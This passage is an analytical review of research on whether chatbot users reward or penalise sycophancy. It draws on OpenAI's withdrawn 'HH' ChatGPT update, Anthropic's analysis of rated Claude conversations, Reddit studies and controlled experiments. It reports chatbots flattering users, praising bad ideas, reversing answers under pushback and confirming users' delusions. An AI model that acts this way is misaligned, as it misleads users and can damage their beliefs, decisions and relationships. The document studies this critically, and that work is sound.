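The HH version of ChatGPT did well with test users, but ChatGPT's most vocal users hated it as soon as it came out. Both can be true because an average can hide the strong reactions of a few users. In a hypothetical test, a company gives 1,000 people the old version of a chatbot and another 1,000 the new one, and a small minority in each group can't stand flattery.

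| Users | Number in each group | Return next day, old version | Return next day, new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly dislike flattery | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 940 | 470 | 510 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 520 |

The new version wins the test because 4 percent more people return, even though it drives away two thirds of the users who hate flattery and would otherwise have returned. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and 6 percent of them would be 30 million people. A small fraction of those people could post a great many complaints on social media, while users who mildly preferred the new version would have little reason to post.

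Users may also enjoy individual compliments but come to dislike constant flattery, since a compliment that is pleasant the first time may be tiresome the twentieth. Thumbs ratings and side-by-side choices usually concern one answer at a time, so they may miss this change. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, which fits this explanation. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, however, people showed little sign of tiring of a sycophantic assistant, although HH's flattery was probably more extravagant than that assistant's.

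Publicity may have mattered too. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Anyone who saw that exchange learned that the chatbot praised even bad ideas. The warning labels that Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues tested gave people similar information, and trust fell a little.

The backlash does not show that HH would have lost users in the long run. By the Sunday after its release, OpenAI had decided to withdraw it, too soon to learn whether the people who complained would have left.

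### How people rated real conversations with Claude

The largest public analysis of ratings from a deployed chatbot is Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, a risk they call disempowerment potential. They compared the share of thumbs up in these conversations with the share across all the rated conversations.

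| Kind of distortion | Conversations with moderate or severe potential | Conversations with signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality: the user may come to believe something false | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgment: the user hands moral judgments to Claude | Above average | Well below average |
| Action: the user hands over personal decisions, or messages that Claude writes | Above average | Well below average |

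The top row is the most relevant to sycophancy. In a separate sample of conversations, Claude most often risked distorting users' view of reality by validating what they already believed. In severe cases, it answered claims of surveillance or divine identity with words such as "CONFIRMED". The other two rows include many conversations in which Claude was obliging but not necessarily sycophantic, such as when it wrote a message to an ex-partner on request. Users may rate those conversations highly simply because they got what they asked for.

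Anthropic's own summary of the research is too general in saying that users tend to rate these exchanges poorly when they appear to have acted on them. In the top row, some users had sent confrontational messages or ended relationships because of a false belief. Most of them continued to hold the belief, and such conversations still received more thumbs up than average.

The low ratings in the other two rows are partly due to how the researchers found the cases. A transcript doesn't show a person's true values, so the classifier looked for signs such as regret. In one group of conversations, users had sent messages that Claude drafted and then written things like "it wasn't me". People who say they regret an exchange will rate it low, while those who sent a drafted message and were happy with the result would not count as cases. The result for value judgments may also rest on few conversations,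 since the researchers found no such case in a separate sample of 1.5 million.

The ratings therefore seem to depend on whether users noticed a problem, rather than whether there was one. They probably also miss some of the regret users feel later. If a woman gives Claude a thumbs up for a message, sends it, loses a friend and never opens the chat again, her thumbs up still counts in Claude's favour.

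Neither column shows that users would have preferred sycophancy to candour. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more candid reply, and users who leave thumbs ratings are not typical. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, so someone might approve of a long exchange despite one flattering answer. The mix of topics is less likely to explain the high ratings, because Sharma and colleagues found a consistent pattern across topics.

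High ratings need not make a model more sycophantic, since companies can combine them with other signals. The researchers had Claude generate 3,600 test conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies. They then had Claude write 32 answers to each and scored them with a preference model, a program that rates replies much as human raters would. It had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting the answers it scored highest made disempowering replies neither much more nor much less common, so the preference model did not reproduce users' apparent preference for such replies or correct for it.

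### What Reddit users say they do

Ratings do not show why people approve of a response or what they do when they notice flattery. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT from July to December 2025.

Some users recognised sycophancy from stock phrases, such as praise for the question at the start of every answer. Others tested for it by proposing a deliberately bad business plan, pretending to be somebody else, or asking another chatbot the same question. Several noticed that ChatGPT reversed its answer when they rephrased a question or objected, and said they could no longer trust it. These methods gave users a basis for comparison that participants in most of the experiments lacked.

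Many users who disliked the flattery kept using the chatbot but wrote instructions asking for criticism, worded their questions neutrally or skipped the compliments. Others moved to a different chatbot or stopped using AI for personal matters. One person complained that ChatGPT approved every idea for a start-up, described settings that made it push back, and reported switching to Grok, a rival chatbot. Posts like these don't show how common each response is.

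Other users valued the validation, especially during a mental health crisis or after a difficult relationship. The researchers estimate that 9.96 percent of the discussion was positive about sycophancy or related behaviour and 9.46 percent negative. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers counted words from lists, a method that can easily count sarcasm as praise. Their 73 search terms included "press", "letter" and "politic" as well as "flattery", so some of the posts they counted may have had nothing to do with sycophancy.

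The study's sample is a larger problem. As Noshin and colleagues acknowledge, Reddit users tend to be younger, more Western and more technical than the general public. People who never noticed the flattery would have no reason to post about it, and those who quietly gave up on ChatGPT might not visit a forum about it. The study is useful for learning how people detect sycophancy, but it can't be used to estimate what share of users do.

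### When ChatGPT became less validating

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5 percent by the end of the year.

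This growth target does not show that a less sycophantic chatbot loses users. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 500 million in April to about 800 million by the autumn. New users could have hidden departures, but a mass exodus seems unlikely. Turley also wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. In December, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reported that Altman had declared a "code red" over the threat from Google. A better rival could therefore explain any weakness in ChatGPT's use that autumn.

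GPT-5's critics may also have missed GPT-4o's warmth rather than its tendency to agree with them. Fortune (2026) described a small group of devoted users who begged Altman not to shut GPT-4o down. OpenAI said that in developing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 it had considered feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". It also let users choose a tone, such as "friendly" or "candid". OpenAI has not published the share of users who choose "candid" and keep it, which would be useful to know.

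No company or independent group appears to have published return rates for a chatbot before and after it became less sycophantic. The public does not know how many people took part in the HH test, how long it ran or how much more often they came back. There are also no public figures on use after the withdrawal, or on whether the users who gave the most thumbs up were the ones who kept using the chatbot.

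Outside researchers can rarely fill these gaps. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three groups study Claude conversations through a tool that showed them only categories and percentages. In early results from a group at the University of Oxford, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. The direction of cause is unclear, because hostile users may provoke disagreement rather than react to it. The percentages also do not show whether users Claude disagreed with came back.

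A company could test whether sycophancy affects return visits by randomly giving some users a less sycophantic version of the same model, equally warm and capable, and counting both groups' visits for several months. Two groups of 100,000 would together make up only one in 2,500 of ChatGPT's weekly users in April 2025.

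## Why the studies disagree

The experiments differ in what people used the assistants for, which assistant the sycophantic one was compared with and what participants rated. The last column of the table gives the sycophantic assistant's result relative to the comparison condition.

| Experiment | Task | Comparison condition | What varied | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Own conflicts | Challenging | Agreement and validation | Quality, trust, return intention | Higher |
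| Rathje and colleagues | Politics | Challenging | Agreement and validation | Enjoyment, choice | Higher |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, one conversation | Own problems | Neutral | Agreement and validation | Four kinds of support | Higher on three, no difference on information |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Own problems | Neutral, challenging | Agreement and validation | Feeling understood, helpfulness | Higher than both |
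| Ibrahim and colleagues, free choice | Own problems | Neutral, challenging | Agreement and validation | Choice of assistant | Chosen by 54.6 percent |
| *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion* | Opinions | Neutral, challenging | Agreement | Trust | Higher than challenging, no reported difference from neutral |
| Hall and Hart | Relationship problems | Default | Validation | Enjoyment | About equal |
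| Naveed and Fain | Policy | Default | Praise and agreement | Respect, satisfaction, trust | No significant difference |
| Bo and colleagues | Repairing programs | Default | Agreement | Helpfulness, reliability | No significant difference |
| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Money and other choices | Default | Agreement (one-sided arguments) | Usefulness, enjoyment | Lower |
| Carro | Factual questions | Default | Praise and agreement | Demonstrated and reported trust | Lower |
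| Sun and Wang | Self-driving cars | Balanced | Each separately | Perceived authenticity | Lower with compliments, higher without |
| Yu and Rau | Written conflicts | Five levels | Praise and agreement together | Trust, competence | Rises, then falls |

### A reward for sycophancy or a penalty for challenge

People may gain nothing from sycophancy and dislike being challenged. If so, a sycophantic assistant should score higher than a challenging one, but no higher than a neutral or default one.

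Comparisons between sycophantic and challenging assistants fit this prediction in personal conflicts, in politics and over three weeks of advice. Comparisons with default chatbots also fit it. Five experiments in the table compared sycophantic assistants with default chatbots, and none found that sycophancy raised ratings.

The comparisons with a neutral assistant are harder to reconcile with the idea that people mainly want to avoid being challenged. Participants in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues felt better understood by a sycophantic assistant than by a neutral one that criticised nobody. In their free-choice experiment, everyone tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, which allows a rough comparison between the reward for sycophancy and the penalty for challenge. Fairly similar numbers of people chose the neutral and challenging assistants, in each case less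 than half as many as chose the sycophantic one. If people had chosen mainly to avoid being challenged, the neutral assistant would have been far more popular than the challenging one and nearly as popular as the sycophantic one. First choices do not show how much people disliked their last choice, so there may also be a penalty for challenge.

The candid assistant that Naveed and Fain tested lost more approval than the one that condemned every user's conduct. If challenge alone lowered ratings, the harsher assistant should have lost more. If the candid assistant's blunt manner was the reason it lost more approval, users were penalizing bluntness rather than challenge.

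A mixture of reward and penalty fits the results better, provided that the reward stops growing at about the level of validation that default chatbots already give.

The choice of comparison condition can't be the only reason the studies disagree, because results vary even among experiments that used a default chatbot. Sycophancy lowered trust among Carro's participants and lowered enjoyment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, but made no detectable difference in the other three experiments.

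### Wanting an answer or wanting support

How much sycophancy hurts an assistant's ratings may depend on whether users need a correct answer or comfort. If so, sycophancy should lower ratings for factual and technical work, and raise them or leave them unchanged for personal problems.

Carro's result fits this explanation, since an assistant that repeats the user's view doesn't help with a factual question. The ratings of support after a single conversation about a personal problem also fit, because the sycophantic assistant scored higher on understanding and care but not on information.

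Yu and Rau come closest to testing the effect of the task within one experiment. They found that trust fell more steeply for work conflicts than for personal ones, and more steeply for disputes about tasks than for disputes about relationships. The first comparison is weaker, because different people answered the work and personal questionnaires and Yu and Rau do not report assigning them at random. Every reader judged both task and relationship disputes, so differences between readers cannot explain the second result. But neither kind of dispute has an answer that a reader could look up, so the experiment does not test whether having such an answer matters. It suggests a related claim, that people value analysis more in practical disagreements.

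The technical task is the main counterexample to the idea that sycophancy appeals to users less when a task has a correct answer. A program has to work, so the students whom Bo and colleagues studied had good reason to mark down a chatbot that went along with their mistakes. They made almost no progress with it, yet rated it about as helpful and reliable as the other chatbot. The policy discussions also fit the idea poorly, because they had no correct answer and sycophancy still had no advantage over the default.

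Users therefore seem to be influenced less by whether they could in principle check an answer than by whether they can see that the assistant is adding nothing. Carro's participants could see that the assistant was repeating their own guess, whereas the students got code that looked helpful. This suggests the task affects ratings partly by making sycophancy easy or hard to recognise.

### Seeing flattery as a tactic

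Flattery may stop working once people recognise it as flattery. The best-known account of this in consumer research is the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994. According to the model, people learn over their lives how others try to influence them, and they interpret an action differently once they recognise it as a tactic. A shop assistant's compliment on your coat sounds friendly when you have stopped to ask for directions, but like a sales technique when you are trying on a coat the shop sells.

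In the model, people use what they know to get what they want from an encounter, so they don't necessarily reject a tactic they recognise. A diner can enjoy a waiter's charm while knowing that he hopes for a tip.

Sun and Wang applied this idea to chatbots before running their experiment. They suggested that people accept one friendly cue without much thought, but that several together can cross a threshold beyond which the behaviour looks strategic. The average authenticity ratings of their four assistants fit this suggestion. The two with only compliments or only agreement scored highest, and the one with both scored lowest. The statistical evidence is weak, so this pattern is encouraging but doesn't confirm their suggestion.

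Carro's results also fit this explanation, since most participants who distrusted the sycophantic assistant without seeing the answers said they did so because it agreed with them. Half of the students who repaired programs noticed no difference between their chatbots, which would explain why they rated the chatbots alike.

However, whether people noticed the sycophancy is an easy explanation to apply after the fact. It is circular to infer from a fall in trust that they noticed, or from a rise that they didn't, and then use that to explain the change. Researchers need to measure what people noticed separately from how they rated the assistant.

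At the end of the three-week experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues asked participants how much their assistant had validated and challenged them, and the answers confirmed that the assistants had behaved as intended. People could evidently tell that the sycophantic assistant was validating them, but they had still rated it as more understanding and more helpful than the neutral one. So noticing validation is not enough to put people off. They may also have to conclude that the assistant would have validated anybody, or that it wants something from them.

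### Praise that people know to be insincere

Some older research contradicts the simple version of this explanation. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *Silicon sycophants*, had 41 people work on a cooperative task with a computer that gave them sincere praise, insincere praise or generic feedback. People in the insincere group knew the praise had nothing to do with their performance, but they still felt better than the generic-feedback group, thought they had done better, and rated both the computer and the interaction higher. Their responses were much like those of the people who received sincere praise.

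With about 14 people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect a difference only if it was about one standard deviation or larger. Insincere praise could have been noticeably less pleasant than sincere praise, and the experiment could still have missed it. Experiments this small also tend to exaggerate the effects they do detect.

The result conflicts less with the persuasion knowledge model than it first appears to. Participants had little reason to think the computer was trying to manipulate them, even if they had reason to think its praise was meaningless because it was given regardless of performance. A chatbot owned by a company that profits from frequent use is closer to the shop assistant, because the company could gain from the flattery.

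Later experiments with flattering computers had less clear results. In two computer games, players did not rate a flattering computer especially highly or accept its suggestions more readily, although it left them calmer. They liked a critical computer less than the others. Criticism seems to have lowered players' opinion of a computer more than flattery raised it.

In *What Triggers Social Responses to Flattering Computers* (2010), Eun-Ju Lee asked why people respond to flattery from a machine. They might treat the machine as human, or they might not be thinking about what it is. Lee's two experiments examined how human the interface looked and how rational and mentally busy the participants were. Human-like cartoon characters raised people's overall evaluations, which is another reason to keep an assistant's presentation constant when testing the effect of flattery.

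Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta separated people's immediate reactions from their considered judgments in *Insincere Flattery Actually Works* (2010). In one study, described by their university, HKUST, 55 students received a blatantly flattering leaflet from an invented department store. They measured the students' instant and considered responses to the store, then asked about their attitudes and purchasing intentions again three days later. According to an American Marketing Association summary, people consciously corrected for the flattery, but a more favourable gut reaction remained and had more influence than the considered view.

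If people respond to chatbots in the same way, they could report less trust on a questionnaire but keep using the chatbot, because answering a questionnaire prompts them to reflect and opening an app does not. The 16 people in Carro's experiment who kept following an assistant that most of them called unreliable would fit this explanation, though they may only have been saving time. None of the experiments in the table measured both gut reactions and later visits.

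A compliment in a shop's leaflet costs the reader nothing unless she buys something, whereas sycophantic advice can leave her with a wrong answer or a worse quarrel. That harm may outweigh the pleasant feeling.

### Telling users about the sycophancy

The most direct way to test the effect of awareness is to change what users know while keeping the assistant the same. Ibrahim and colleagues did this with warning labels, which seem to have removed only part of the sycophantic assistant's advantage in trust and in users' intention to return. There is no sign that awareness turned this advantage into a loss like the one Carro found.

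Perhaps many participants ignored the banner. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) gives some idea of how many people miss such notices. In its experiment, 1,500 people discussed policy issues with a chatbot, and a third of them were first shown a disclosure that it intended to persuade them. Afterwards, 79 percent of that group said they remembered the disclosure. Some were probably guessing, because 30 percent of people who had seen no label said they remembered one stating that the chatbot was AI. If people who missed the disclosure guessed "yes" at the same rate, about 70 percent had noticed it.

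If that figure also held for the warning about sycophancy, the fall in moral trust of 0.18 standard deviations across all participants would be a fall of 0.26 among those who noticed the warning. This is still slightly less than the assistant's original advantage of about 0.3. The estimate of 0.26 is probably too large, because the warning stayed above the chat for the whole conversation and was therefore harder to miss.

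The two notices also differed in content. The disclosure, which stated the chatbot's intent, made the chatbot less persuasive. The sycophancy warnings described how the chatbot might behave, and they did not make participants significantly less sure that they were in the right. According to the persuasion knowledge model, people see a compliment as a tactic when they perceive an intent to persuade behind it. A label explaining that a company had tuned its chatbot to keep people talking might therefore lower trust further. But one chatbot was trying to change people's minds and the other was siding with them, so the wording may not explain the different results.

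Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a general warning may not feel personally relevant, because people tend to think such influences work on others. Seeing the assistant contradict itself might be more convincing. The woman who cancelled on her brother could read the same assistant's reply to his side of the story. If it had told him he was right too, she would know its support for her meant little. An experiment that measured trust before and after such a demonstration would be a much stronger test than one that used a banner.

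### Feeling understood and trusting the assistant's competence

A sycophantic reply might make an assistant seem both kinder and less competent. Two experiments on similar replies could then reach opposite conclusions if one measured how kind the assistant seemed and the other measured how competent it seemed.

*When Flattery Backfires* (2026) reports a study in which 167 participants received product recommendations from a brand's AI agent. Flattering replies made the agent seem warmer but less authentic. A researcher would have concluded that flattery helped if they had asked only about warmth, or that it did harm if they had asked only about authenticity.

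Other results show a similar split between trust and perceived warmth or empathy. In personal relationship conflicts, Yu and Rau's readers found the most effusive replies warmer than those one level below, but their trust had peaked at a less effusive level. The warnings about sycophancy lowered trust but left people feeling just as understood and cared for. Among Rehani and colleagues' onlookers, chatbots that seemed more sycophantic overall also seemed more empathetic (correlations of 0.32 and 0.24), but overall sycophancy had almost no relation to trust.

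However, the choice of outcome does not explain why whole experiments point in opposite directions. In the live conversations about personal conflicts, sycophancy raised performance trust, moral trust, quality ratings and return intention by similar amounts. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, it lowered both usefulness and enjoyment. If the outcome decided the result, performance trust should have fallen in the live conversations and enjoyment should have risen in the other study. This explanation also does not fit the onlookers, who did not expect the more sycophantic chatbots to be more enjoyable to talk to (correlations of −0.03 and −0.04).

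Questionnaires may hide some differences between ratings, because people who like an assistant tend to score it higher on everything. The scales also overlap. Yu and Rau measured trust with three items on trustworthiness, honesty and reliability, so their results cannot show whether effusive replies made readers doubt the assistant's character or its ability. Their warmth scale included "sincere" as well as "warm" and "friendly", so warmth ratings may have fallen partly because the praise seemed fake rather than cold.

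The values people say they want from AI are another outcome, and they seem to conflict with how people rate assistants. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale (2026) in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. But people who want the truth can still prefer an assistant that agrees with them if they take agreement as a sign of accuracy.

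People can also object to sycophancy without saying that it damages trust. In the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues collected, only about 1.3 percent reported that sycophancy had damaged trust, while a far larger share expressed serious concerns about it.

### Seeing one reply or several

People should notice excessive flattery or agreement more easily when they can compare replies. If so, a sycophantic assistant would do worse in experiments where each person sees several assistants than in those where each person sees one.

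Yu and Rau's results fit this explanation, because their readers judged a series of replies and trusted the effusive ones less. The free choice between three assistants is a better test, because participants discussed their own problems and had to act on the comparison. More than half still chose the sycophantic assistant. The students who repaired programs used both chatbots in turn, and half of them noticed no difference. Two of the clearest results against sycophancy, in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* and in Carro's experiment, came from people who had used only one of the assistants being compared.

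Side-by-side comparison is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a sycophantic assistant to lose. It may still expose extravagant compliments better than quiet agreement. Yu and Rau's top level of sycophancy was effusive, so it would stand out next to a restrained reply. In the free-choice experiment, the assistants had identical instructions on tone, so gushing praise did not distinguish the sycophantic one.

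The free-choice experiment also had no group that used only one assistant, so it cannot show whether trying the others made the sycophantic assistant less appealing.

Whether readers are being flattered or watching someone else be flattered may matter more than the number of replies. In *Observing flattery* (2013), Chan and Sengupta studied people who watched someone else receive a compliment that seemed sincere. They argue that onlookers may approve of the flatterer when they think about it, but also spontaneously compare themselves with the recipient, which can make their reaction more negative. Onlookers could therefore rate flattering chatbots lower than users would, and the negative correlations that Rehani and colleagues found between flattery and trust might not hold for the people being flattered.

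This explains the fall in Yu and Rau's experiment less easily. They asked readers whether the assistant was siding "with me", so readers had to answer as if the problem were their own. Cheng and colleagues' participants who read written dilemmas also imagined themselves as the narrator. For machine-like replies, their gain from sycophancy was at least as large as in the live conversations, so reading a reply instead of receiving one does not by itself make people dislike sycophancy.

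### Explanations that the experiments cannot separate

Most of these explanations can be true together. A factual task can make sycophancy easier to notice, noticing it can lower trust without making people feel less understood, and the comparison condition affects how large any loss or gain appears. The exception is the claim that sycophancy benefits people only by sparing them from being challenged, which the neutral comparisons contradict, at least for personal advice.

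The hardest explanations to separate are the type of task and whether users notice the sycophancy. Carro's participants needed an answer and could see the assistant repeating their guess, so both explanations predict that they would trust it less. Separating the two requires a factual or technical task where the sycophancy is hard to see, and a personal task where it is obvious. Existing experiments include a rough version of each.

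| | Sycophancy easy to notice | Sycophancy hard to notice |
|---|---|---|
| User needs an answer | Carro: trust fell | Bo and colleagues: no significant difference |
| User wants support | Yu and Rau, effusive replies to relationship conflicts: trust fell, but less steeply | Cheng and colleagues: trust rose |

Trust was lower in the left-hand column for both kinds of task, which favours noticing as the more general explanation. The kind of task seems to affect how much trust users lose.

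I would not put much weight on this table. Bo and colleagues' result comes from 24 students, and the evidence that Cheng and colleagues' participants failed to notice the sycophancy is weak. The studies in the bottom row also used different comparison conditions. Yu and Rau found a fall relative to moderate validation, whereas Cheng and colleagues found a rise in trust relative to an assistant that condemned the user. Trust might not have risen at all relative to a moderately supportive assistant.

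Differences between participants are less likely to explain the conflict. In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that ratings varied with some traits, including gender, agreeableness and use of AI, but none of the traits they tested significantly changed the effect of sycophancy. The choice of model does not explain much either. Cheng and colleagues, Ibrahim and colleagues, and Sun and Wang all used versions of GPT-4o, and their results range from a clear gain to a gain that depends on compliments.

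A single experiment could separate the effect of the task from the effect of noticing sycophancy if it used the same default assistant as the comparison throughout. Each task would need four groups: a sycophantic and a default assistant, each with and without a demonstration of how the sycophantic one behaves. With about 350 people in each group, or 1,400 for each task, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting that the demonstration changed the effect of sycophancy by 0.3 standard deviations. The three-week experiment had 1,364 participants, so recruiting about that many for each task is feasible.
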